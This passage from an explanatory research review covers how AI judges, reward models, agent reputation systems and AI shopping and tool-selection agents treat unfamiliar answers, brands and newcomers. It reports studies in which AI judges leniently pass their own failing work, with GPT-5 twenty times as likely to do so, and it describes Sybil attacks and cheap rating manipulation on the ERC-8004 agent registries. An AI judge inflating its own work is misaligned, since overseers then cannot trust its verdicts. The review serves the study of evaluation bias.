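Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of the comparisons. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them. Among the pairs with a consistent winner, the average family lift was 21 points instead of 6.7. The higher figure isn't a better estimate, because the consistent pairs are not a random sample and some judges contribute more of them than others.

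#### Self-preference at equal familiarity

If familiarity explained all of the favouritism, judges should show none among equally predictable answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that checked answers against lists of specific requirements. For programming tasks, each requirement was a test that could be run on the program, so the researchers knew the correct verdicts. When a requirement had not been met, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own work with how often it wrongly passed work by unrelated models. They reported the comparison as a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference.

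They sorted all answers by perplexity and looked at the most predictable quarter. In that quarter, the self-preference ratio across nine judges was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for medical conversations. Self-preference therefore remained in programming even among familiar answers, but little was left in medicine. The test is inexact because a judge's own answers could still be more predictable than others within the same quarter. In the less predictable quarters, the judges had too few of their own answers for a reliable estimate.

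Self-preference was more clearly linked to self-recognition. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each answer. In programming, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. A judge could recognise its own text partly because the text is predictable, so recognition and familiarity may not be separate causes. In the medical conversations, however, the two Llama judges wrongly passed their own work less often than other models' work, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71.

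When a judge picks a related model's answer over an unfamiliar model's, the comparison can't show whether it overrated the first or underrated the second. Pombal and colleagues counted undeserved passes, so their ratio measures leniency towards the judge's own work. Either error hurts an unfamiliar model competing for first place, but leniency towards other models doesn't affect it if it only has to meet a fixed standard.

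#### The same answer in another language

Translating an answer can make it less familiar without changing its content. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. They showed seven AI judges pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, with one in English and the other in another language. They told the judges to ignore the language.

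When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was also in English, which shows that they favoured English answers, right or wrong. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. One multilingual judge, Aya-Expanse-32B, still nearly always favoured English, while another, M-Prometheus-14B, nearly always favoured the language of the question.

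Perplexity explained only part of this bias. When M-Prometheus-14B compared English and Chinese answers, its preference correlated with the difference in perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation in that preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. The unexplained bias was largest for languages with little data, such as Yoruba.

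There are two reasons for caution. First, Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity by having GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style, and they could not check all the rewrites by hand. Errors in the rewrites would make perplexity look less important than it is and language more important. Second, the amount of data doesn't fully predict how well a judge handles a language. When both answers were in the same language, judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that similarity to English may matter.

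Some of the judges also had near-random accuracy in Yoruba and Swahili. A judge that can't understand an answer has little basis for scoring it, whatever its preferences. Wataoka and colleagues similarly note that surprising (high-perplexity) text may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand. The judge would then have reason to be unsure, but when it must pick one of two answers, the unfamiliar one loses.

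None of these studies has isolated familiarity as a cause. Awuni and colleagues describe an experiment that would, by changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Translating the answer comes close, but it also changes how well the judge can read it. Rewording it in the same language would avoid that problem if people who read both versions found them equally clear.

### Penalties that designers add on purpose

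Developers also discourage unusual answers deliberately. When they train a language model against a reward model, they normally keep a copy of the language model from before this training, called the reference model. They then reward high scores but subtract a penalty as the trained model moves away from the reference. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref)

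The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities *π* have moved from the reference model's. It is multiplied by a weight *β* that developers choose. For a single answer, the penalty is *β* · log(*π*/*π*_ref). If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was, the penalty is about 4.6*β*, since log(100) ≈ 4.6.

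The best trained model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to *π*_ref · e^(*r*/*β*). Suppose the reference model gives a conventional answer 10% of the time and an unusual one 0.1% of the time, and *β* is 0.1. The unusual answer then needs a reward 0.46 higher to become as common as the conventional one. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the unusual answer is bad or how uncertain its reward estimate is.

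Typicality bias adds to this penalty. With the bias in the reward, the unusual answer's true quality has to be higher by (*α* + *β*) · log 100. If *α* is also 0.1, the required lead doubles to 0.92, although the developers chose only half of it. (The 0.57 from HelpSteer would not fit here, because it applies to the average per token and this formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

The bias also changes how often the trained model gives each of several equally good answers. Their proportions would otherwise match the reference model's, but the bias makes them follow the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + *α*/*β*. If *α* equals *β*, two answers that the reference model gave 80% and 20% of the time end up at about 94% and 6%. In extreme cases the model keeps giving nearly the same answer, which researchers call "mode collapse". In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples,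 a model asked five times for a joke about cars told the same joke about a fork in the road every time.

#### Why an unpenalised reward model is risky

The usual reason for these penalties is that a reward model makes larger errors on answers unlike its training data, and choosing the highest-scoring answer favours those it has overrated. Suppose a language model writes 100 familiar answers and 10 strange ones, all equally good. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the familiar answers, the highest-scoring one will be overrated by about 0.5 on average. If the standard deviation is 1 on the strange answers, the highest-scoring one will be overrated by about 1.5. A strange answer will therefore usually win, although it is no better. The same effect favours the noisier group when an employer takes only the applicants with the top raw scores.

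The penalty can improve results, as it did in Yu and colleagues' mathematics experiment. But the reference model's probabilities are only a proxy for how reliable the reward model is on a given answer. A short calculation in an unusual notation, for example, can be rare under the reference model but easy to score.

A second kind of penalty is meant to measure reliability more directly. Developers train several reward models and lower an answer's score when the models score it differently. In this invented example, the rule subtracts half the standard deviation of the models' scores from their average.

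| | Familiar answer | Unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from five reward models | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The unusual answer has the higher average but loses after the penalty. Unlike the reference penalty, this rule doesn't penalize an unusual answer if all five reward models agree that it is good. But it doesn't protect against errors they share, and reward models built on the same starting model may share many. Fein and colleagues also note that such groups of reward models make scores steadier overall but cannot isolate and remove a particular bias.

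#### When selection repeats

A small preference for typical answers can remove unusual ones if developers train each new model on the selected outputs of the last. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unusual but equally good. For each training example, the developer draws two answers at random and keeps the one that a selector prefers. A typicality gap of 0.57 implies that the selector picks the unusual answer in 36% of pairs that contain one of each kind. Unusual answers then fall to 7.5% of the total after one round and 2.2% after five. If the selector always keeps the more typical answer, an unusual one survives only when both answers are unusual, so the share falls to 1% after one round and 0.01% after two.

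The calculation assumes that each round's data completely replace the old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites proofs that variety inevitably collapses in that case, however large the model is. It also cites work in which training stayed stable when generated data were added to the original human data. Another argument it cites is that languages with little data and marginalised communities may be affected first, because they often fall in the parts of the data with few examples.

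Training doesn't always make a model's answers narrower. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a model's output can be less varied or more varied than the human text it should match, and that training on examples can correct either error. But that result concerns training by imitation, and the same paper notes that training on preferences has been found to reduce variety.

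The model may also still be able to produce the unusual answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with its probability. The request for car jokes then produced five different ones. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. An overseer that prefers typical answers could still reject the extra ones, so the method helps only if something other than that overseer chooses among them.

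### Correct answers in an unusual form

When a question has a known right answer, researchers can check directly whether an overseer rejects good work because of its form. Fein and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. They had a language model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the result, then checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

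An older reward model favoured long solutions, but several newer ones were more likely to prefer a wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them rewarding length for its own sake, and seem to have overcorrected. The reward models' accuracy also fell, by 22.6% on average, when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

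These results show that a reward model can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. They are not evidence of data-richness bias, because long or hedged answers are not necessarily unfamiliar. Fein and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the penalty for hedging. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, then removed that direction from the activity before the model computed its score. The reward models then penalised hedging less, and their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. But Fein and colleagues class sensitivity to particular models' styles, the bias closest to a bias against unfamiliar answers, among those that resist such a simple correction.

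Automatic answer checkers can make cruder mistakes. A checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" if its reference answer is "1/2". A test that runs a program avoids this problem because it checks only the output. Proofs are harder to check automatically when they are written in ordinary language. A grader has to follow the argument, and may reject a valid proof for taking a different route from the reference solution.

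The reference answer can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49. Several of its correct answers were at first marked wrong because they disagreed with the human solutions, which the graders trusted more, and not because their style was unfamiliar. The model had found errors in those solutions.

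Such mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and errors in the references and the model's answers are independent. If the model is wrong on 20% of questions, about 14% of the answers that the checker rejects will be correct. If the model is wrong on only 2%, about 66% of the rejected answers will be correct, because most disagreements will come from errors in the references. A developer who counts every rejection as a model error would underestimate how much the model had improved.

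Overseers often make the opposite mistake and accept work that is wrong. In Pombal and colleagues' programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing work as failing work by unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because it compares two fairly small error rates, as 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

Errors by stronger models were also harder to catch. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs on which the judges averaged less than 70% accuracy. For Gemma-4B, a much weaker model, the figure was 19%. A stronger model's mistakes may look more like good work, so a judge that relies on appearance could accept them while rejecting a correct answer in an unusual form.

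Adding judges catches some of these errors. When five judges from different families voted, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to about 4. But the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's program had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". Across 1,850 such results, the judges agreed on which ones to wrongly pass more often than they would by chance.

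## How do reputation systems treat an AI agent with no record?

An AI judge can grade a newcomer's answer by reading it, but a reputation system depends on reports from others who have dealt with the agent.

For each interaction, a typical system records who rated which agent, when the job took place, how well it went and sometimes evidence such as a payment record. Other agents read these entries, or a score based on them, when choosing a tool or hiring another agent. Marketplaces use them to rank their listings. If an agent has no entries, designers can show a middling score, leave the score blank or leave the agent off the list. In all three cases, a reader looking for the best-rated agent will probably pass it over.

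### Cairn, where ratings expire

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Each rating has a score *s* from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight *w*, which is 1 for direct use and 0.5 if the rater inspected something without running it. A small AI model can write the rating automatically after each tool call.

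Cairn keeps two totals for each agent, *α* for good evidence and *β* for bad. Both start at 1, which corresponds to the uniform prior. A rating adds *ws* to *α* and *w*(1 − *s*) to *β*, and whatever a total holds above 1 then halves every three days. If *n* is the weighted number of ratings that remain after this decay, Cairn calculates

mean: *μ* = *α*/(*α* + *β*)

confidence: *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3)

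score: *cμ* + (1 − *c*) × 0.5

The formula shrinks an agent's score towards 0.5 twice, first through the starting totals and then through the confidence.

One perfect full-weight rating gives a newcomer a mean of 0.67, a confidence of 0.25 and a score of 0.54. When an agent asks Cairn for recommendations, Cairn by default omits anything with a confidence below 0.3, so this newcomer doesn't appear. A second perfect rating soon afterwards would put it on the list only briefly.

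| Perfect ratings, received together | Confidence | Score | Time until confidence drops below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | already below |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.54 | already below |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.9 days |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 8.9 days |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 18.8 days |

The decay limits the advantage of a long history. An agent with 100 perfect ratings drops off the list in under three weeks if nobody rates it again. Chard and colleagues chose this because services change and an old rating may describe software that no longer exists. But the decay favours agents that get a lot of work, because they have more recent ratings. By Cairn's formula, a perfect agent with one rating a week never reaches the 0.3 floor. A perfect agent with one rating a day peaks at about 0.72, which is lower than the score of about 0.78 for an agent that succeeds only 80% of the time but gets 20 ratings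 a day.

Cairn scores an unknown agent differently from a bad one. If a reader asks about a particular newcomer, Cairn returns a score of 0.5 with a confidence of 0, which Chard and colleagues define as "no signal". As in subjective logic, the confidence value distinguishes a newcomer from an agent with a long, mixed record.

A newcomer can also reach the minimum of two ratings easily, because the formula counts ratings, not raters. One enthusiastic customer could supply both. An owner could also supply them through a fake customer, and Chard and colleagues call such attacks a fundamental threat.

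Readers can also search Cairn by describing a task. The search compares the description with raters' written reasons, so it can't find a tool that nobody has rated. In a test on 218 tools and data sources, the one that an agent had used was among the top five results for 65% of queries. For tools and sources with mostly bad ratings, the figure was 34%, because complaints resemble task descriptions less than success stories do. A tool may be missing from the results because it is new, it is bad or the search failed. Chard and colleagues warn readers not to treat a missing tool as safe, but its absence isn't evidence that it is bad either.

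### A filter that stops the evidence

Chard and colleagues also tested Cairn's scoring in a simulation. Each agent repeatedly picked another agent, gave it a task, saw whether the answer was right and rated it. Some agents, which the researchers call liars, always gave wrong answers. The confidence formula used 5 instead of 3. The results are averages over 100 runs.

The researchers varied how agents picked each other and used the F1 score to measure how well Cairn identified the liars. F1 combines the share of flagged agents that were liars with the share of liars that Cairn flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

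| How agents picked each other | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to the score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The first two methods kept sending some work to low-rated agents, and the resulting ratings exposed the liars. The filter cut off this work, so the evidence against the liars stopped growing. If every agent Cairn flagged under the filter was a liar, an F1 of 0.07 would mean it found fewer than 4% of the liars.

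The filter may still have protected users from liars while leaving Cairn unsure which agents were bad, because one bad rating puts a new agent's score below 0.5. But it could also keep honest newcomers out of work, much as a refused loan can keep a credit file thin. Under the simulation's formula, even one perfect rating gives a confidence of only 0.17, which is too low to pass. F1 doesn't measure how many honest agents the filter kept out.

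Picking agents in proportion to their scores gives newcomers more of a chance. An agent with no record has a score of 0.5, so others pick it about half as often as an agent with a nearly perfect score. Some of that work will go to liars, but in the simulation the work they received was enough to identify nearly all of them.

The simulation also included agents that behaved well at first and then began giving wrong answers. Cairn flagged 95% of them within the simulated period. Other agents mostly avoided a flagged agent, so the evidence against it decayed. They then tried it again, and Cairn flagged it again. Forgetting therefore gives bad agents a fresh start too, and each fresh start causes a few failed tasks for other agents.

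An active agent's record can contain a lot of popularity data but very little information about quality, as Chard and colleagues found in a field study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. They had a language model rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. An agent's average rating had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03) or with its karma, the platform's running total of approval (0.02). The median karma was 116 among agents with high ratings and 117 among those with low ratings. The ratings measured the quality of comments, not of work, and every agent in the sample was already active, so the study can't show how newcomers compare with established agents.

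### ERC-8004, where one rating can be enough

Cairn's operators can change its formula and decide who may submit ratings. ERC-8004 is a public standard for recording agents and their ratings on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It has been running on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026, and defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services.
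- The reputation registry stores ratings from customers, each with a number and optional tags that describe what it measures.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by running a job again.

The validation registry could be the most useful registry for a newcomer, because an agent could have its work checked before it had any customers. But Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that nobody had deployed it on the main networks by May 2026. They collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, including 173,473 registrations.

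| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviewers' ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
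| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never had a link to a file. The test for a working agent rejects files with the wrong type label, so the true shares of working agents may be somewhat higher. On Base, though, the number of rated agents is nearly four times the number that pass the test, so most rated agents there can't have had a valid file with a declared service.

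OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that about 95% of the AI agents registered on Ethereum by June 9, 2026 had no customer feedback. Refusing every agent without feedback would exclude nearly all of them, though most of the excluded agents probably do nothing.

#### Why the plain average favours short records

The reputation registry provides a function that returns the plain average of the ratings a reader selects, but it has no official score. If an established agent has 200 ratings that average 95 out of 100, and a newcomer has one rating of 100, the newcomer ranks first by that average. Cairn's formula would instead give the established agent about 0.94 and the newcomer 0.54.

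Xiong and colleagues calculate how many top ratings it takes to raise an average. If *n* is the number of existing ratings, *m* their average, *τ* the target and 100 the highest allowed value, the number required is

*n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*), rounded up

An agent with 50 ratings that average 80 needs another 50 ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. A newcomer needs only one, which typically costs about a quarter of a cent on Base. Most records are short, so many rated agents' averages are nearly as easy to raise. Where ratings appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with one more rating of 100.

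The deployed registry accepts ratings up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, rather than capping them at 100, so a single extreme value can move any average. Even a long record gives little protection. The agent with the most ratings has 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would lower its average to zero. The registry also accepts numbers that aren't ratings. On Base, 730 entries above 100 recorded revenue, so a reader who averaged everything would mix dollars with quality ratings.

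ERC-8004's plain average gives too much weight to thin records, the opposite of data-richness bias. It can also hurt honest newcomers, because anyone except an agent's owner or operator can rate the agent without proving they have used it. A rival can give a new agent a zero as its first rating for less than a cent. At least 98.7% of the ratings that Xiong and colleagues examined on each blockchain had no payment record or link to a task.

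An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard required each agent to authorise a customer before that customer could rate it. This would have stopped strangers from lowering a new agent's score, but an agent's owner could still have authorised fake customers. The draft described the rule as only a partial defence against spam.

#### What remains without the suspicious ratings

A Sybil attack uses many fake identities to manipulate a system that counts identities. To find suspected Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first sent it money, then flagged reviewers with the same source as a coordinated group. Shared funding isn't proof, because unrelated people can get their first funds from the same exchange or platform. But the largest groups also gave the same scores with the same tags to one agent after another, which looks automated.

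When the researchers removed the ratings flagged as suspicious, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no valid feedback left. Among agents that still had some, the flagged ratings had raised the median agent's average score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

As a defence, the standard says readers are supposed to specify whose ratings to count, and the client library *erc8004 0.3.4* on docs.rs requires a non-empty list of reviewers. The library also returns the number of ratings with the average, so readers could apply their own shrinkage. But these precautions bring back the cold-start problem. A reader who trusts only ten reviewers will see no rating for any agent those ten have never used, including an honest newcomer with several satisfied customers.

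Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of a mean, capping each reviewer's influence, and giving more weight to scores from many separate, evidence-backed reviewers. All three would make reputations harder to fake, but the third would also lower the standing of honest agents with only one or two real customers. The researchers leave the effects on new agents to future work.

An agent's record also doesn't reliably carry over from one blockchain to another. Xiong and colleagues compared the scores of agents registered on more than one blockchain and found no significant correlation, so a reader on Ethereum can infer very little from a good reputation on Base.

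### Anduin, where payments replace ratings

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) infer trust from payments rather than ratings. Their data cover payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically. Over 157 days, there were 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking of providers. It looks at the providers the buyer already pays, finds other buyers who also pay them, and scores the further providers that those other buyers use. Ramji and colleagues give an example in which a buyer has paid $4 to a known provider. A second buyer has paid $8 to the same provider and $8 to an unfamiliar one, and a third has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways of scoring the unfamiliar provider:

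1. The strictest lets the other two buyers' evidence count only up to the $4 that the first buyer spent, so the score is 4.
2. Another applies the $4 limit to each of them separately. The second buyer contributes 4 and the third contributes 1, so the score is 5.
3. The last multiplies the $4 by the number of connected buyers who have paid the unfamiliar provider, which is two here, and lets them share the total. The score is 8.

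An attacker can create thousands of fake buyers, but they add nothing to a fraudulent provider's score until they pay a provider that the real buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules the fraudulent provider's score can't exceed what the attacker spends at honest providers. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers and that no honest buyer has paid the fraudulent one.

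In tests with 813 buyers, the provider that Anduin's third rule ranked first was the one the buyer paid next 23.6% of the time. Ranking providers by how many buyers had paid them was right 3.7% of the time. Counting connected buyers, regardless of the amounts they paid, did about as well as the third rule, at 23.2%, but an attacker could reach the top of every buyer's list for $358. Under the third rule, the same attack would cost $8,259, or 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent.

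This protection puts new providers at a disadvantage, because they stay unrated until at least one connected buyer pays them. Until then, they are missing from the list that buyers choose from, rather than on it with a low score. When Anduin weights payments by dollar value, an honest newcomer whose first payment is one cent would have a score of at most one cent. The median buyer's list has 370 candidates, so the newcomer would probably be far down it. Anduin also can't recommend anything to a new buyer who has never paid anyone.

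The tests can't show how often good newcomers lose out. They include only the 3,649 "mature" providers that at least two buyers had paid during a 90-day window, so they leave out purchases from brand-new ones. They also count a ranking as correct if it predicts whom the buyer pays next, whether or not that provider does good work. If buyers tend to choose popular services, a ranking can score well by favouring them too. Even among mature providers, 9.3% of buyers went on to choose one that the 90-day version of Anduin had no path to.

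### AgentReputation, which leaves the cold start open

An agent with a long record can still be new to a particular type of task. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of task, with a note of how strictly the work was checked.

In one example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that holds $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security tasks, which automated scanners checked. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits. Human experts checked the audits, which had an 85% success rate. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. With separate cards, the second agent gets the job because its evidence is more relevant and more reliable.

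Keeping a separate card for each type of work corrects one form of data-richness bias, since 500 debugging tasks reveal little about an agent's skill at security work. But it also makes every record shorter. If an agent has done 100 tasks spread evenly over ten types, each card holds only ten results, and the agent has no record when it tries an eleventh type. How much this matters depends on how well skill in one type of work predicts skill in another. Chishti and colleagues assume that it doesn't. A system that gave some weight to results from related types of work would rate experienced agents more generously in a new field, though it would sometimes be wrong about them.

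Chishti and colleagues describe a tension between protecting clients from agents with no cards and letting legitimate newcomers build a reputation. They list possible solutions, such as larger deposits, low-risk tasks in a sandbox and demonstration tasks, but leave the right balance to future experiments. Their paper proposes a design and reports no test results, so it offers no evidence about how newcomers would fare.

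### Do web and payment gatekeepers require a history?

The first check many agents face is a list rather than a reputation score. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of about a fifth of all websites, keeps a directory of "verified" bots and agents that site owners can choose to admit.

Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, an earlier version of its rules, required a minimum record of more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. Cloudflare said a bot needed that much traffic to show up in its sampled data. A small or new service therefore couldn't qualify, however well it behaved.

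Cloudflare's current policy, *Verified bots* (July 1, 2026), lists two requirements and no traffic minimum. A bot must identify itself honestly, for example with a cryptographic signature or a published list of its network addresses. It must also behave well, which includes following each site's crawling rules, keeping to a reasonable request rate and having no observed attacks or evasion. A new bot can meet the last condition on its first day, since that condition doesn't require a record of good behavior.

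The review process also focuses on identity. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, an August 2026 post on Cloudflare's blog, describes automated checks of whether a bot duplicates an existing entry, has a distinctive name and has a working proof of identity. If the bot passes, Cloudflare can add it to the directory right away. The number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, so reviewing each one by hand had become impractical.

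Vercel and Visa also check identity. According to its *Bot Management*, Vercel confirms that a bot's requests come from network addresses known to belong to the bot's operator. Companies that want their agents to make payments through Visa's system must obtain approval, complete certification programs and register in a directory so that Visa can check each agent's signature. Merchants can then use Visa's protocol to recognise approved agents. None of these steps requires a minimum number of past transactions, though certification may be harder for a small developer than for a large company.

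Proof of identity lets a gatekeeper link an agent to someone who can lose access, but it doesn't show how good the agent's work is. It also doesn't guarantee entry. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), unverified bots stay blocked by default, and verification only makes a bot eligible within categories that the site owner allows. Since September 15, 2026, on sites that newly join its network, Cloudflare has by default blocked AI agents and crawlers that collect training data from pages with advertising. This rule depends on the type of bot, so an agent with a long, clean record would be blocked just as a new one would.

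## Do AI agents favour established tools, brands and sources?

Many AI agents choose tools and sellers without consulting a reputation system. The agent's language model was trained on text about some of these tools and sellers, and what it learned serves as a record of their reputations. A shopping agent may also see ratings and reviews on the page, which serve as a second record.

### One real brand against nine invented ones

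In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend one skincare product from a list of ten. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names that the models didn't recognise. All ten had the same price, ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. Their Incumbent Advantage Index is the real brand's share of recommendations divided by the 10% it would get by chance, so 1 means no preference and 10 is the maximum.

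The index was 10, because the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

Chu and Hou then paired a real brand with an invented one. The invented brand won 4% to 6% of the time when the specifications were identical, and 64% of the time when its rating was 0.1 stars higher. They estimate by interpolation that it would win half the time with a lead of about 0.075 stars, or with 1.6 times as many reviews.

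A further test varied a product's brand, specifications and list position, and recorded its rank among ten products. Specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, list position 6.5% and brand only 1.2%.

| Specifications | Average rank, real brand | Average rank, invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

These findings are consistent if brand works as a tiebreaker. Among identical products, even a slight preference for a known name can decide every choice. The 1.2% is low partly because Chu and Hou's specifications ranged from very good to very bad, which moved a product from first place to last under any brand. Brand would have explained much more if they had tested only medium specifications, where it moved a product by about four places.

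The index also can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one once it reaches its maximum. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found the same problem with marketing claims. The study gave models two matched products, added a sentence of marketing to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. With each of six wordings, the models chose the marketed product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

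Chu and Hou's 0.075-star threshold is an average across models that differ widely. An invented brand with a 0.1-star lead won 92% of pairings with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini 3 Flash and 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude, no lead tested raised the invented brand's share above about 42%.

### Liking the known or distrusting the unknown?

The models may have favoured real brands because they had learned good things about them, or marked down invented brands because they had no information about them. As with AI judges that favour related models, choices between real and invented brands aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

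Chu and Hou argue for the first explanation. If the models had a strong aversion to unknown names, an invented brand would need a large advantage to overcome it, but a small one was enough. The advantage it needed also depended on its rival, whereas a general penalty for unknown names should be the same against any rival. In a follow-up with USB cables and batteries, an invented brand with a 0.1-star lead won 43% of pairings against Anker and 67% against Duracell.

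Neither argument rules out a small penalty, because a small penalty would also be easy to overcome and could exist alongside different opinions of Anker and Duracell. One detail of the skincare study even points towards a penalty. EltaMD beat the invented brands in every Chinese trial, even though the models named it at most 20% of the time when Chu and Hou asked in Chinese for the five best sunscreen brands.

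In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to rank five real product pages for each of 24 Italian shopping questions. They replaced the brand and product names on one page and left the other text unchanged. The page's average rank worsened from 3.21 with its own names to 3.65 with invented ones, a drop of 0.44 places. They also tested other real brands on the page, each with the same invented product name. A better-known brand ranked only 0.05 places above a less-known one, a difference that could be due to chance, but the less-known brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one.

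Recognition therefore mattered more than fame, which looks more like a penalty for unrecognised names than a preference for the names the model has read about most. But the less-known brands weren't truly obscure, because the researchers picked them from brands that AI search engines had already mentioned. An invented brand also differs from a new one, because a real start-up usually has a website and a few customers, and a model may suspect that a name with no trace at all is fake.

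The loss of 0.44 places is much smaller than the effect in Chu and Hou's first test. A tiebreaker would have a smaller effect here because the five pages described different products, which gave the models other reasons to choose.

### Choosing among interchangeable tools

Agents often use outside services through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, sorted 50 APIs into ten sets of five that could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They gave seven models 100 requests per set and repeated each request five times, so that every API was at the top of the list once. They then measured how far the choices departed from equal shares:

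*δ* = ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

Here *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to API *i*, and *K* is the number of APIs. If one of five APIs gets 60% and the others get 10% each, *δ* is 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. The maximum with five APIs is 0.8.

The models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 on average, and most of them favoured the same APIs. Blankenstein and colleagues applied the same formula to list positions and got scores between 0.17 and 0.50. They matched the APIs by function, but the APIs could still differ in speed or reliability, so equal shares are only a rough standard of fairness.

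Uneven shares don't show that models favour tools they have more data on. The best predictor of an API's share was how closely its description matched the request, and all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. The researchers therefore tested exposure directly by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million further tokens filled with the description of a single language-detection API. That API's share of choices within its set rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to 12.8% by the end.

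The researchers kept the requests and settings the same, so the extra training caused the increase. The training brought a neglected API closer to an equal share, which would be 20%, without making it a favourite. The experiment covers only one API and one small model.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which a second model, Qwen3-14B, lists the APIs that can handle a request, and the system picks one of them at random. Of the APIs the model listed, 99.6% were suitable (its precision), and it listed 88.6% of all the suitable ones (its recall). New and old APIs on the list are equally likely to be picked, but an API the model misses can't be picked at all. Because the recall figure is an average, it doesn't show whether the model misses unfamiliar APIs more often. Random choice also ignores differences in quality, so it works best when the suitable APIs are about equally good.

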